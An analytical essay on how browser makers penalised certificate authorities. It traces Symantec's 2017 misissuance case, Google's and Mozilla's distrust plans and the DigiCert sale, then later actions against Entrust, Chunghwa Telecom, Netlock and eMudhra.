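- At Certsuperior, inadequately trained people were issuing certificates, staff without the necessary clearance could do so too, and nobody could read the published statement of its practices. Before 2016 its auditor had no WebTrust licence.
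- Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.
- CrossCert's audit did not cover all the Symantec intermediates that it could use. The auditor told Symantec that CrossCert had narrowed the scope to save money.

Certisign's reports seemed to be in order to Mozilla, though the latest was overdue. The three companies accounted for about 20,000 more active certificates.

Both figures are from a third set of answers, in which Symantec also offered to provide log entries for all "30,000+ certificates". So the certificates were logged, but nobody could have learned from the logs what was wrong with them, because CrossCert and Symantec issued from the same intermediates. Symantec confirmed that nobody could reliably tell from a certificate which company had checked the applicant.

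The Chrome team was no longer willing to rely on the checks behind the 30,000 certificates, but nobody had shown that all of them were false. Google described them all as part of the "scope of misissuance", which is defensible if "misissuance" covers any breach of the rules, but easy to misread. A press report reproduced in CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) stated flatly that Symantec had misissued at least 30,000 certificates. TuneTheWeb's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* criticized Google for not writing "potentially".

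In April Symantec published the results of its review so far. The totals and percentages below follow from its figures.

| Partner | Active certificates | Reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 (2.4%) |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 (5.3%) |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 (0.4%) |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 (0.8%) |
| Total | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 (2.1%) |

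The errors included misspelt company names, addresses that used an old name for Mexico City, and certificate details that the documents did not support. Symantec revoked these certificates within 24 hours.

Symantec was reviewing its own business, and it still had more than a quarter of the certificates to review. For CrossCert, it repeated the checks from the beginning. For the other three partners, it used software to visit each site and see whether the certificate was installed. An installed certificate is fairly good evidence that the site's operator wanted it. Where the software couldn't confirm this, Symantec went back to the partner's files. Mozilla objected that the files might be unreliable too, given the state of the audits. Even so, probably no more than a small fraction of the 30,000 certificates were false.

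### Symantec's defence

The Baseline Requirements tell a CA to revoke a certificate, normally within 24 hours, once it learns that it issued the certificate in breach of the rules. Some people argued that Symantec should therefore revoke every certificate its four partners had approved. Steve Medin, who represented Symantec on Mozilla's mailing list, disagreed. In *Symantec Response T* (2017), he wrote that revocation disrupts the people who depend on a certificate and "should be reserved for cases where there are clear security risks". He argued that CrossCert's main remaining fault was bad record-keeping and that there was no evidence against the certificates from the other three partners. Symantec would check them all and revoke those that failed.

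Sleevi replied that the Baseline Requirements contained no such exception. He asked whether Symantec was requesting permission to break them or believed it could ignore rules it disagreed with. Symantec treated a missing record as a reason to check the certificate again, while Sleevi treated it as a breach that already called for revocation. His reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a CA could otherwise escape revocation by keeping poor records. But Symantec had the stronger case on the consequences. Replacing 30,000 certificates in a day would have broken many honest sites to catch a few errors, and Google's own plans gave site owners months.

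Symantec also blamed the auditors. It stopped accepting reports from Ernst & Young's offices in Korea and Brazil, and argued that it had been entitled to rely on WebTrust audits until then. Mozilla answered that the reports had contained clear warnings, which Symantec had failed to notice or follow up. Mozilla also said that only luck had prevented something like CrossCert from happening at the other partners, but it praised Symantec for quickly shutting down the whole partner programme.

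Mozilla's list went well beyond the partners. An Italian bank, UniCredit, had run its own CA under a Symantec root and persistently broken the Baseline Requirements. Symantec knew that UniCredit lacked the proper audits but did not cut it off until October 2016, after UniCredit had issued a certificate despite an agreement to stop. Three of the four partners had also issued EV certificates without the required audits. Symantec discovered this, rechecked the information in the certificates and found it sound, but did not tell Mozilla.

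According to TechTarget, Markham, who again led Mozilla's investigation, rated six of the charges as major and struck out two. The first of these two was that a flaw in Symantec's ordering system had let customers view, reissue or revoke each other's certificates. Symantec could not reproduce the flaw, and Mozilla had no compelling evidence against its account. The second was that Symantec had overlooked further partners when it shut down the programme. Symantec replied that the companies in question could not issue website certificates, and Mozilla accepted this for lack of evidence to the contrary. The second charge had some basis, however, because Symantec's April answers listed 340 active certificates that relied on checks by six former partners, for which it had no audits.

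Mozilla was also partly responsible for the delay in acting. Symantec's audit reports for 2015 had listed serious failings, including unauthorised employees who could issue certificates and partners without valid audits. Mozilla had not objected when it received the reports, and now thought it would be unreasonable to punish Symantec based on those reports alone.

### Four plans in four months

The Chrome team opened the argument over the penalty with its plan of 23 March. It cited the failures of supervision, and also the way Symantec had handled the inquiry, disclosing problems only when somebody asked about them. Immediate distrust was too risky because so many sites used Symantec. Between March and July the parties considered four plans:

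| Plan | Existing certificates | New certificates | Who issues them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, March | Rejected in steps as the maximum age falls from 33 to 9 months | At most 9 months | Symantec |
| Symantec, April | All remain valid, with more audits | Normal lifetimes, with 3 months as an option | Symantec |
| Chrome, May | Those from before June 2016 rejected by January 2018 | Normal lifetimes if another CA repeats all the checks | Another CA, from August 2017 |
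| Final, July | Those from before June 2016 rejected in April 2018, the rest in October 2018 | As in May | Another CA, from December 2017 |

Under the March plan, Symantec could have remained a CA, but with an inferior product. Chrome would lower the maximum age of Symantec's certificates in steps of six months, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine in Chrome 64. The stable version of Chrome 63 would leave the maximum unchanged because many companies freeze changes to their systems over the winter holidays. The nine-month limit on new certificates would contain the damage from further misissuance and let the web move away from Symantec within nine months if it had to.

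Chrome would also stop displaying Symantec's EV certificates as EV for at least a year. This would have hurt Symantec's best customers, such as PayPal, which had paid more for a display their visitors would no longer see. Symantec called this penalty unjustified and pointed to figures from Netcraft, an internet research company, showing that Symantec's EV certificates complied well with the rules. Google's evidence was mostly about ordinary certificates, but Symantec had let companies without EV audits issue EV certificates.

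Site owners found the plan confusing. The announcement defined a certificate's age as its whole lifetime, from its start date (notBefore) to its expiry, while an accompanying document defined it as the number of days since the start date. Ayer asked which was correct, because a new two-year certificate would fail in September 2017 under the first definition but last for nine months under the second. One developer pointed out that the plan was gradual only for the web as a whole, since someone with a single site would see it break on a single day. He suggested that Chrome show progressively stronger warnings instead. Sleevi replied that Google had considered this, but that browsers would still send private data over connections that might not be secure. Others accused Google of punishing bystanders. One of them, who had already lost a StartCom certificate, demanded that Google make Symantec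 repeat its checks rather than break customers' sites.

Mozilla let Symantec propose its own remedy, as it had with WoSign. In late April Symantec (2017) proposed eleven measures. Outside auditors would examine every active EV certificate and all of Symantec's rechecks of its partners' certificates. Symantec would undergo WebTrust audits every quarter until it had passed four in a row without exceptions. It would offer three-month certificates to customers who wanted them. For certificates that lasted more than nine months, it would check the domain again at nine months, free of charge. It would also commission a security assessment that included simulated attacks.

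Symantec argued that Google's plan would badly hurt customers. Some had built devices and phone apps that accepted only Symantec's certificates, and would have to rewrite the software to use others. Many large organisations did not know everywhere they used the certificates and estimated that planning a move could take months or years. Symantec added that, as far as it knew, its misissuance had not harmed any customer.

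The offer would have given outsiders much better information about Symantec. But every certificate would have stayed valid and Symantec would still have done the checks, so browser makers would have had to trust it while they waited for the results. The offer also relied heavily on audits, which had repeatedly failed to prevent problems or to make Symantec act on them, so a promise of more audits was worth less than it would have been in 2015.

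### Handing issuance to another CA

After meeting Symantec on 12 May, the Chrome team proposed a different arrangement, which Markham (2017) relayed in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*. Symantec would build a new system and apply to have it trusted. Until the root programs accepted the new system, one or more independent CAs, called Managed CAs, would issue certificates for Symantec's customers. Symantec could still sell the certificates and collect the paperwork, but could not itself verify any of the information.

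A Managed CA had to have run its own trusted roots for at least two years. If it misissued a certificate for a Symantec customer, Google would treat this like misissuance from the CA's other systems and would also hold Symantec responsible. A careless CA would therefore risk its own business, more than Symantec's registration authorities had. Auditors would report on the new operation at least every 90 days in the first year and every six months in the second.

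To speed up the change, a Managed CA could at first reuse Symantec's old checks, but the resulting certificates could last only about 13 months. From November 2017 it would have to redo the domain checks, and from February 2018 all the others. Certificates it had fully checked itself could have normal lifetimes and the EV display. Symantec welcomed the plan as less disruptive than the earlier one, mentioning the normal lifetimes and the EV display.

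Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla supported the move to new systems but doubted that outside CAs should take over the checks. Her most serious concerns were about the third parties Symantec had used, not its in-house work. She preferred that Symantec hire more staff and undergo extra auditing. Her worry about third parties was reasonable, but the Managed CAs, unlike Symantec's partners, answered directly to the root programs. An in-house solution would also have meant relying on Symantec's promises again. She also wanted to limit new certificates from the old system to about 13 months, so that browsers would not have to trust that system for another three years.

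### Why 1 June 2016 became the dividing line

Under the May plan, Chrome would keep accepting Symantec's existing certificates if they met its CT rules and were issued on or after 1 June 2016, when the logging penalty from 2015 took effect. It would stop accepting older ones. If Symantec or a partner had issued a certificate to the wrong person after that date, the domain's owner had a reasonable chance of finding it in a log. An earlier certificate might never have been logged, so it could stay hidden until somebody used it.

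Google used the date to distinguish risks that outsiders could monitor from risks that they could not. The date did not separate good certificates from bad ones, since CrossCert approved 106 of the 127 test certificates after it, and Symantec supervised its partners no better in late 2016 than before.

Chrome applied the rule to the notBefore date, which WoSign had falsified to evade a similar cut-off. Symantec had little to gain from doing the same, because Chrome would have rejected a certificate backdated to before the cut-off and demanded SCTs for an old one dated after it.

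### The final plan and the sale

In July, Medin (2017) reported in *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal* that Symantec had invited other CAs to bid for the work. He proposed dates that he called "aggressive but achievable". The Chrome team announced its final schedule on 27 July, and Markham (2017) passed it on to Mozilla's community in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*.

The schedule was slower than the earlier ones but covered more certificates. In May Google had been willing to keep accepting those issued after 1 June 2016, but now it would reject them too, in October 2018. By then their owners would have had more than ten months to get replacements from the new operator. For the older certificates, Markham had wanted a deadline of 1 December 2017, but Google chose April 2018. It ruled out October 2017 because site owners would have had too little notice, and the versions of Chrome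 due between December and early 2018 because their preparation or release overlapped with the holidays. Markham asked whether Mozilla should act sooner on its own, which would have made Firefox the first browser to break the affected sites. Mozilla eventually planned its steps for May and October 2018, and later delayed the second.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records how Google carried out the plan:

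- Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old system had issued after 1 December 2017.
- Chrome 66 rejected those issued before 1 June 2016.
- Chrome 70 rejected all the rest, for a small percentage of users at first and for everyone after several weeks.

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) exempted only the few intermediates under Symantec's roots that other organisations ran and had audited independently. Symantec had told Mozilla in April that only Google and Apple still had such an arrangement. The exemption was reasonable because Symantec did not check applicants or issue certificates for either company, but it also spared Google from replacing its own certificates.

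Instead of building the new system, Symantec announced on 2 August 2017 that DigiCert would act as the Managed CA and buy its whole certificate business. Under the announced terms, Symantec would receive about $950 million in cash and roughly 30 per cent of DigiCert's shares. It therefore lost its place as a CA but kept a large financial interest in the business that took over its customers. Ayer thought any company would have found it hard to become a reseller for a competitor, as the plan required while the new system was being built.

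DigiCert took over checking and issuing certificates on 1 December. So many requests arrived that day that some customers had to wait, and Rowley (2017) apologised on DigiCert's behalf. The CA/Browser Forum meanwhile prohibited CAs from delegating domain checks to outside companies, which Symantec had done with CrossCert.

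## Why was Symantec not too big to distrust?

Four years before Google proposed its plan, researchers in the Netherlands suggested that the largest CAs were too big for browser makers to remove. In *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues asked why DigiNotar had lost its place in the root stores in 2011, when Comodo, GlobalSign and Verisign had kept theirs after their own break-ins. They thought the reason was probably that punishing DigiNotar broke few sites, while removing a market leader would have broken a large part of the web. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had warned after the DigiNotar affair that CAs of this size might be "too large to fail". Symantec had bought Verisign's certificate business in 2010, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft once again revokes VeriSign digital certificates* (2023), so the researchers had named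 one of the brands that Google later acted against.

The argument that the largest certificate authorities (CAs) were too big to distrust relied on a December 2010 scan of the web, which found about 1.5 million valid certificates. Three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, had issued more than three quarters of them. A break-in at one of these companies could expose more people than a break-in at a small CA, and browser makers would also find it harder to respond. The argument also implies that if site owners expect browser makers to spare the largest CAs, they have a reason to buy from those CAs, which makes them larger still.

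The comparison with DigiNotar was weak evidence, however. An intruder had created 531 false certificates at DigiNotar, whose records were too unreliable to show the full damage. Asghari and colleagues accepted that the breach was severe, so browser makers might have removed DigiNotar even if it had been large. ENISA was also thinking of an emergency in which browser makers would have to drop a CA within days, which they never tried with Symantec. The Symantec case therefore shows that browser makers can remove a very large CA given time, but not that they could do so within days.

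### How large Symantec was

Symantec's share of valid certificates was more than 30 per cent in January 2015 but had fallen by March 2017. The Google Chrome team also reported that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42 per cent of Firefox's certificate checks.

Google warned that the Firefox figure greatly overstated the likely disruption. Firefox counted certificate checks, so a site with a million visitors added far more to the figure than a site with ten, although each owner might have only one certificate to replace. Many of the busiest sites also renewed their certificates automatically or used certificates too short-lived to be affected by the March plan. Google had no figure of its own because Chrome did not record which CAs its users relied on.

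A later scan came closer to measuring the work involved. In February 2018, *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018) tested the million most visited sites, with and without "www". About 1.01 million of these addresses supported encryption, and about 103,000 of those, or 10 per cent, had a Symantec certificate that Chrome was going to reject that year. By then, site owners had known the final dates for six months.

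### What made removal possible

Browsers treat valid certificates from different CAs much the same. A site owner could therefore buy a replacement from any trusted CA and install it months before the deadline without visitors noticing. Asghari and colleagues described certificates of the same class as technically perfect substitutes, although the price of an organisation-validated one ranged from $38 to $1,172. Customers who paid the higher prices were mostly buying reputation and support.

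Some customers could not switch so easily. Symantec had bought several of the oldest CAs, and some old devices recognised those CAs' roots but not those of newer competitors. Price could be an obstacle too. In the discussion of Google's plan, a former StartCom customer complained that the big American CAs charged more than ten times as much, and that none offered certificates with unlimited wildcard names (each of which covers all of a site's subdomains).

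Replacement also depended on other CAs having the capacity to take on Symantec's customers. GoDaddy and Comodo were already large, and Let's Encrypt issued certificates for free. Grindal and colleagues describe Let's Encrypt as now issuing the majority of domain-validated certificates. DigiCert still did most of the work. Rowley (2018) recalled in *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust* that the initial rush lasted from 1 December 2017 until early February. DigiCert had to replace Symantec's systems, hire and train staff, and check every customer again. It replaced more than five million certificates in the first year, according to Vigilance Security Magazine. A sudden distrust would have sent all these customers to other CAs at once.

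Browser makers could spread the change out because every certificate contains a start date. *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* describes how Chrome applied the first stage:

1. Chrome looked for any of 58 Symantec keys in the chain of certificates.
2. It accepted the chain if it also found one of 11 exempted keys.
3. Otherwise, it rejected the site's certificate if the notBefore date was before 1 June 2016 or after 1 December 2017.

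In the February scan, this rule affected 11,510 addresses, while another 91,627 would fail only in October. The April deadline therefore tested the distrust on about a ninth of all affected addresses. Browser makers could also test each step on volunteers who used unfinished versions of their browsers. From October 2017, Chrome showed a warning in its developer tools if a site's certificate would fail in April. Companies that needed longer could turn off the distrust on their own computers until 1 January 2019 (Google, 2018).

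Agreement between browser makers made distrusting Symantec less risky for each of them. Google had warned that if only one browser rejects a CA, people tend to blame the browser. Chrome could take this risk more easily than most, since it accounted for more than half of all browsing, according to TuneTheWeb. Google still worked out its final dates with Mozilla, and Apple announced its own plan in 2018.

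Microsoft joined later and was more lenient. It set a separate cut-off for each of 14 Symantec roots, from 30 September 2018 to 1 January 2020 (Microsoft, 2018). Certificates issued before the cut-off would work until they expired, and Internet Explorer on older versions of Windows would also accept later ones. Site owners still had to replace their certificates for visitors who used Chrome. A few browsers with enough users could therefore force the change without everyone's agreement.

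Finally, Symantec could sell the business and remain a large security company, because certificates were only one of its products. *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune, described the sale as a way out of the feud with Google. The buyer, DigiCert, was a working CA that took over customers' accounts and would replace their certificates free of charge for the period they had paid for. The sale helped but was probably not essential, because Google had already planned for other CAs to issue certificates to Symantec's customers. It also did not lift the penalty. Mozilla stated that the change of owner had not altered its plans, which was sensible, since the purchase did not improve the checks that Symantec and its partners had already made.

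### What Symantec's size bought

Symantec got much more time than WoSign and StartCom. The table shows how long Chrome took to reach each stage, counting from GitHub's complaint to Google about WoSign on 17 August 2016 and from Ayer's post about Symantec on 19 January 2017.

| Stage | WoSign and StartCom | Symantec |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date for new certificates | 21 October 2016 (2 months) | 1 December 2017 (10 months) |
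| Chrome first rejects older certificates | January 2017 (5 months) | April 2018 (15 months) |
| Chrome rejects all certificates | September 2017 (13 months) | October 2018 (21 months) |

Symantec's count would be 37 months if it started from the google.com precertificate of September 2015, which led only to the logging requirement.

Size explains only part of the difference, since WoSign's lies had given the browser makers a reason to act quickly. But in its final announcement, which Markham passed on, Google gave the scale of Symantec's operation as a reason for allowing site owners more time. It acknowledged that April 2018 was much later than August 2017, the date it had first proposed for removing the older certificates.

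This delay weakened security, because for eight extra months Chrome kept accepting certificates issued before June 2016, which Chromium describes as the ones most at risk. Google reserved the right to move faster if it learned of new dangers. The delay also reduced disruption, because some of the old certificates expired in the meantime and their owners would have had to replace them anyway.

Symantec's shareholders did much better than StartCom's, because Symantec sold its certificate business and StartCom had to close. But Symantec's size did not save its place as a CA, and Google did not postpone the removal again after announcing the final schedule.

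### What happened at the deadlines

Many site owners waited until shortly before each deadline to replace their certificates. In early March 2018, about 1 per cent of websites still had certificates that Firefox 60 would reject, according to Mozilla. By the day before its release on 9 May, the figure was below 0.15 per cent. The February scan had found that icloud.com, tesla.com and wechat.com were among the sites due to fail in Chrome in April.

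The October deadline affected many more sites. Around the middle of the year, Mozilla found that 3.5 per cent of the million most visited sites still had certificates that it was going to reject, down by more than a fifth in two months. In September Rowley put the figure at 1 to 2 per cent. Comodo CA, a competitor of DigiCert now called Sectigo, counted certificates across the whole web and reported more than 800,000 sites at risk in *SSL Certificate Distrust Issue Persists; 800K+ Websites Globally Remain at Risk*. Comodo had a commercial interest in worrying DigiCert's customers, but even its count had fallen from more than a million two months earlier.

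Mozilla then postponed its own deadline. It had switched on the final stage of the distrust in Nightly, its test version of Firefox, on 13 August and planned to release it to everyone in Firefox 63 on 23 October. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) announced on 10 October that well over 1 per cent of the top million sites were still unprepared, and moved the change to Firefox 64. Mozilla acknowledged that the delay added some risk but judged that it served its users' overall interest. It thought the owners of those sites either had not heard about the change or were waiting until the last moment, although DigiCert was offering free replacements and had made millions of calls and sent millions of emails.

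Google went ahead with Chrome 70 in mid-October, so Mozilla's delay gave site owners little relief. The delay did spare Firefox users some warning pages while Google was pressuring the owners through Chrome.

Scott Helme, a security researcher who regularly scans the top million sites, produced a much lower estimate. TechRadar's *Chrome browser security tweak could badly impact loads of popular websites* reported that he had found just over 1,100 affected sites shortly before the October deadline, including those of the colour company Pantone and the city government of Tel Aviv. Mozilla's figure implies more than 10,000. Helme had explained in February that his method missed many sites because his program visited only each site's main address, without encryption, and recorded a certificate only if the site redirected it to an encrypted page. It also missed subdomains and anything that a page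 loaded from elsewhere. Mozilla's figure is probably closer to the truth, though neither count measures how many people saw a warning.

The remaining 1 per cent probably had enough time. They had known the final dates for more than a year, and in the spring most of the late owners had acted in the last two months. A longer schedule might have helped large organisations find all their certificates, but many other owners would probably have waited for the new deadline.

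### The Symantec root that Windows kept

Replacement was much harder for software than for websites. Developers sign their programs so that a computer can check who made them and whether anyone has altered them. These signatures also depend on certificates and roots, and many programs released between 2006 and 2018 relied on one Symantec root, known as VeriSign G5. A site owner can install a new certificate in minutes, but nobody can easily replace the signatures on millions of installed copies of a program.

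Microsoft ran into this problem in August 2023. On 23 August, customers of the security firm Airlock Digital noticed that Windows had begun to treat signatures based on the G5 root as invalid. Airlock Digital's *Microsoft's Revocation of Verisign's G5 Root Certificate* (2023) traced this to a setting that disabled the root. System administrators also reported that the accounting program QuickBooks would not load. By 25 August, Microsoft had restored a setting that kept signatures from before a cut-off date valid.

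Airlock Digital could not find out whether Microsoft had made the change on purpose, or whether it reversed it because of the disruption. DigiCert told Airlock Digital that Microsoft should have distrusted the root in May 2019. But DigiCert told SiliconANGLE that the plan had been to keep old signatures working and that Microsoft's change had affected valid ones. So the incident does not prove that Microsoft tried to remove the root and failed. Apple managed the problem by treating websites and signed software separately. DigiCert's *Symantec Legacy Root Distrust Dates* records that Apple distrusted the G5 root for websites in July 2018 but for signed software only in September 2021.

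Symantec was the same size in both cases, so the difference suggests that how easily customers can replace a product matters more than how many customers it has.

### Site owners who had done nothing wrong

Symantec broke the rules, but its customers had to do much of the resulting work. TuneTheWeb, whose author helped to run a site with a Symantec EV certificate, estimated that companies would spend thousands of hours on the March plan, although their only mistake was choosing a popular CA. Free replacement certificates did not compensate them for that labour. Even the 2016 logging requirement, which should have been harmless to customers, had caused trouble because a bug in Chrome stopped copies that had not been updated for about ten weeks from opening Symantec sites. The author's team spent weeks working out why some customers could not log in to its Android app.

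One critic in the Chrome discussion argued that a Symantec certificate was very unlikely ever to harm anyone, and that Google was using customers to punish the company. Others replied that customers should blame Symantec, and that nobody can rely on any certificate from an untrustworthy certificate authority. The second claim is too strong, since most of the certificates were probably sound and Google went on accepting them for months. A better reply is that nobody outside Symantec could pick out the bad ones. TuneTheWeb conceded that only Symantec could supply a list of them, and that browser makers would then have to trust the company whose word was in doubt. Leaving all the certificates in place would have put the risk on internet users in general, who had not chosen Symantec.

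The objection is stronger against sudden distrust than against the plan Google adopted. Long notice and free replacements reduced the harm to most owners to an inconvenience. Security was another reason to spare them, because people who see too many warning pages learn to ignore the warnings, as both Google and TuneTheWeb pointed out.

### Google's conflicts of interest

Google was also a kind of CA, since it issued certificates for its own sites from one of the intermediates that Chrome exempted from the distrust. Asghari and colleagues had found that Facebook and Microsoft also issued certificates for their own sites. A browser maker that issues certificates could gain from weakening other CAs, and it looks bad when a company writes a penalty and exempts itself. But the exemption had a sound reason and also covered Apple.

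TuneTheWeb suspected that Google had a different motive, which was to force through changes it had failed to win by vote. The Google engineer who presented the March plan had recently proposed limiting all CAs' certificates to 12 months, and the CA/Browser Forum had rejected the idea. Members of Chrome's security team had also said that EV certificates were of little use. The March plan would have put both ideas into effect against Symantec.

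But Google later dropped both measures, which it probably would not have done if they had been its real aim. Mozilla, which competes with Google for users, also ran its own investigation of Symantec and wanted to remove the older certificates sooner than Google did. Google did have a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it changed the outcome. Google's position would have been much weaker if it had been the only judge.

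### Who checks the browser makers?

Symantec had no independent body to appeal to. Google had opened the discussion under its public procedure for changes to Chrome's engine, which normally requires approval from a group of designated engineers. In July 2017, Google announced that it would skip this approval and treat the matter as a decision about its own product. It explained that the procedure was designed for technical features and did not yet suit decisions about CAs.

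The risk of losing users limits what browser makers can do, and in this case public criticism did too. Google and Mozilla published their evidence, answered questions from the public and changed their plans in response. TuneTheWeb doubted the March plan but praised Google for discussing it openly.

But this openness was voluntary. The Google Chrome team noted in 2017 that neither Apple nor Microsoft announced such decisions before carrying them out. In 2023, Microsoft changed the G5 root without public notice. A week later, Han (2023) complained in *Microsoft has revoked CAs without releasing note or announcements in ccadb*, a post to a mailing list for root programs and CAs, that Microsoft had confused system administrators and had still not explained the change there.

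## Has distrust worked as a sanction since 2018?

Browser makers have kept removing CAs since the Symantec case and have learned to do it with much less disruption. There is less evidence that the threat of removal has made the remaining CAs more careful.

The first cases after Symantec involved small companies. Google stopped trusting Camerfirma, a Spanish CA, in 2021 after years of rule violations. In late 2022 Mozilla and Microsoft acted against TrustCor, a company registered in Panama, because researchers had linked it to a firm whose code collected data from people's phones. Mozilla had no evidence that TrustCor had misissued a certificate. In 2024 the browser makers acted against Entrust, a much better-known CA.

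### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Entrust sold certificates mainly to large organisations such as banks and government agencies. On 27 June 2024, Google's root program announced in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. The announcement listed numerous recent breaches of the Baseline Requirements, some of them wilful, along with late and incomplete incident reports, broken promises and a tendency to blame others. In one case, from March 2024, Entrust's EV certificates lacked a web address that the rules required. Entrust at first declined to revoke them because it thought the error was harmless. Symantec had made a similar argument in 2017.

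Google had given Entrust two chances to explain how it would improve. Dickson found the second report only superficially better than the first, and its promises too similar to ones Entrust had broken over more than six years. His list contains no forged certificate and no deception like WoSign's. Google removed Entrust mostly for how Entrust responded to its mistakes, which is a lower threshold than Mozilla applied in 2016.

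Google originally set the cut-off for 31 October 2024, which gave 126 days' notice. A participant in *Distrust of Entrust by Google*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, wondered why Google was waiting so long. Google then moved the date to 11 November to match a major release of Chrome. Apple's cut-off was 15 November and Mozilla's was 30 November, according to DigiCert's *Entrust Distrust Banner*, a page aimed at winning Entrust's customers.

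Entrust arranged to resell certificates from another CA, SSL.com, and in January 2025 announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo. It left the market much as Symantec had, by selling its certificate business to a competitor.

On 30 May 2025 Google announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of 31 July. The Chrome security team cited compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress, but did not list incidents as it had for Entrust. Anyone judging whether the penalty was fair had to read the two companies' public incident reports. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) added that the companies still had to follow the rules while their roots remained in Chrome. Otherwise, Google might remove the roots sooner or restrict the domains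 for which the companies could issue certificates.

Google's notices do not give the share of websites that used any of these CAs. The figure would matter less than it did for Symantec, because site owners could keep each certificate until it expired and only then had to switch to a different CA.

### A cut-off that the CA does not control

Chrome could spare existing certificates because it had begun dating them by their signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) instead of the notBefore date, which WoSign had falsified. It accepts a certificate only if the earliest SCT is from before the cut-off. The log sets that date, so the CA cannot backdate a certificate on its own. Apple had tried something similar in 2016, but Chrome made the method a standard feature.

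A CA cannot get round the cut-off by leaving out the SCTs. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that Chrome and Safari, which together have more than 90 per cent of the browser market, reject certificates that are not in several logs. The CA would need a log's operator to issue an SCT with a false date. The operator would be taking a considerable risk, because the SCT would be a promise that the log had not kept, and anyone who had saved the log's signed hashes from that time could prove it.

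Mozilla has had its own way to set a cut-off date for trusting a root's new certificates since Firefox 78 in 2020, according to Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes*, and first used it for the remaining Symantec roots. Its cut-off for Entrust probably still relied on the notBefore date, because Firefox did not require SCTs until 2025, although DigiCert describes that cut-off as based on SCTs. Entrust would have gained little by backdating certificates, because Chrome would have rejected them.

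The new method also eases the problem of CAs that seem too large to remove. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) proposed redesigning revocation to avoid collateral damage to websites. Chrome's method spreads this damage over the remaining life of the old certificates, which was at most 398 days for Entrust's customers. The CA/Browser Forum has since reduced the limit for new certificates to 200 days.

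Continuing to trust a CA's old certificates after distrusting the CA makes sense only if most of those certificates are sound. Google judged Entrust unreliable but did not judge its existing certificates dangerous. In October 2026, however, Google faced a CA whose keys other people could work out.

### eMudhra

eMudhra, an Indian company, had been one of roughly a hundred CAs that the major browsers trust, according to MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*. When it sought a place in Mozilla's root store in 2018, it cited its work for the Indian tax authorities and army.

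On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne reported that eMudhra had generated the keys of eight intermediates with almost no randomness, which made the private keys easy to recover. Wayne proved this by signing the message "We have a problem here" with each key. Anyone else who recovered a key could have impersonated any website. Firefox and Chrome blocked the intermediates the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), Chrome's block covered every certificate with one of these keys and took effect without an update or restart. With a cut-off by SCT, browsers would have continued to trust any false certificate that an attacker had already logged.

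Five days after the report, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. According to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026), the company said that this business brought in about 1 per cent of its revenue, that it had revoked the intermediates within 14 hours, and that nobody had used them to issue website certificates. Its shares fell 20 per cent that day, as Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* reported. Investors evidently feared it would lose more than 1 per cent of its revenue, though they may have been reacting to the flaw itself as much as to the loss of browsers' trust.

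eMudhra's departure did not end the matter. Google had removed one of its two roots from Chrome and was still asking how the company generated and handled its keys. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* found the answers unconvincing and set a cut-off of 16 November for the second root. Mozilla also removed a root. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, the public file on the case, links to complaints that two Indian government websites no longer loaded in Firefox. If eMudhra was right that no website used the eight intermediates, these sites probably relied on the removed root in some other way.

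The table shows how much notice Google gave in each case.

| CA | Cut-off in Chrome | Notice | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | 11 November 2024 | 137 days | Valid until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 31 July 2025 | 62 days | Valid until they expire |
| eMudhra, eight weak intermediates | 17 October 2026 | None | Rejected at once |
| eMudhra, second root | 16 November 2026 | Less than four weeks | Valid until they expire |

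Browser makers can act within a day when they have to, at least against a small certificate authority (CA). Nobody knows how they would respond if someone stole eight keys from a CA with hundreds of millions of certificates.

Other software is slower to catch up. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* warned that many programs do not check for revoked certificates and would keep trusting the intermediates until someone updated the programs. Some operating systems copy Mozilla's list of roots but lose part of the information. In July 2026, Oldach (2026) pointed out in *secure/caroot* that FreeBSD still trusted one of Chunghwa's roots, although Mozilla's data set a cut-off of 15 April 2025 for it. A plain list of trusted roots has no place for a cut-off date, so its maintainers must either keep the root or remove it.

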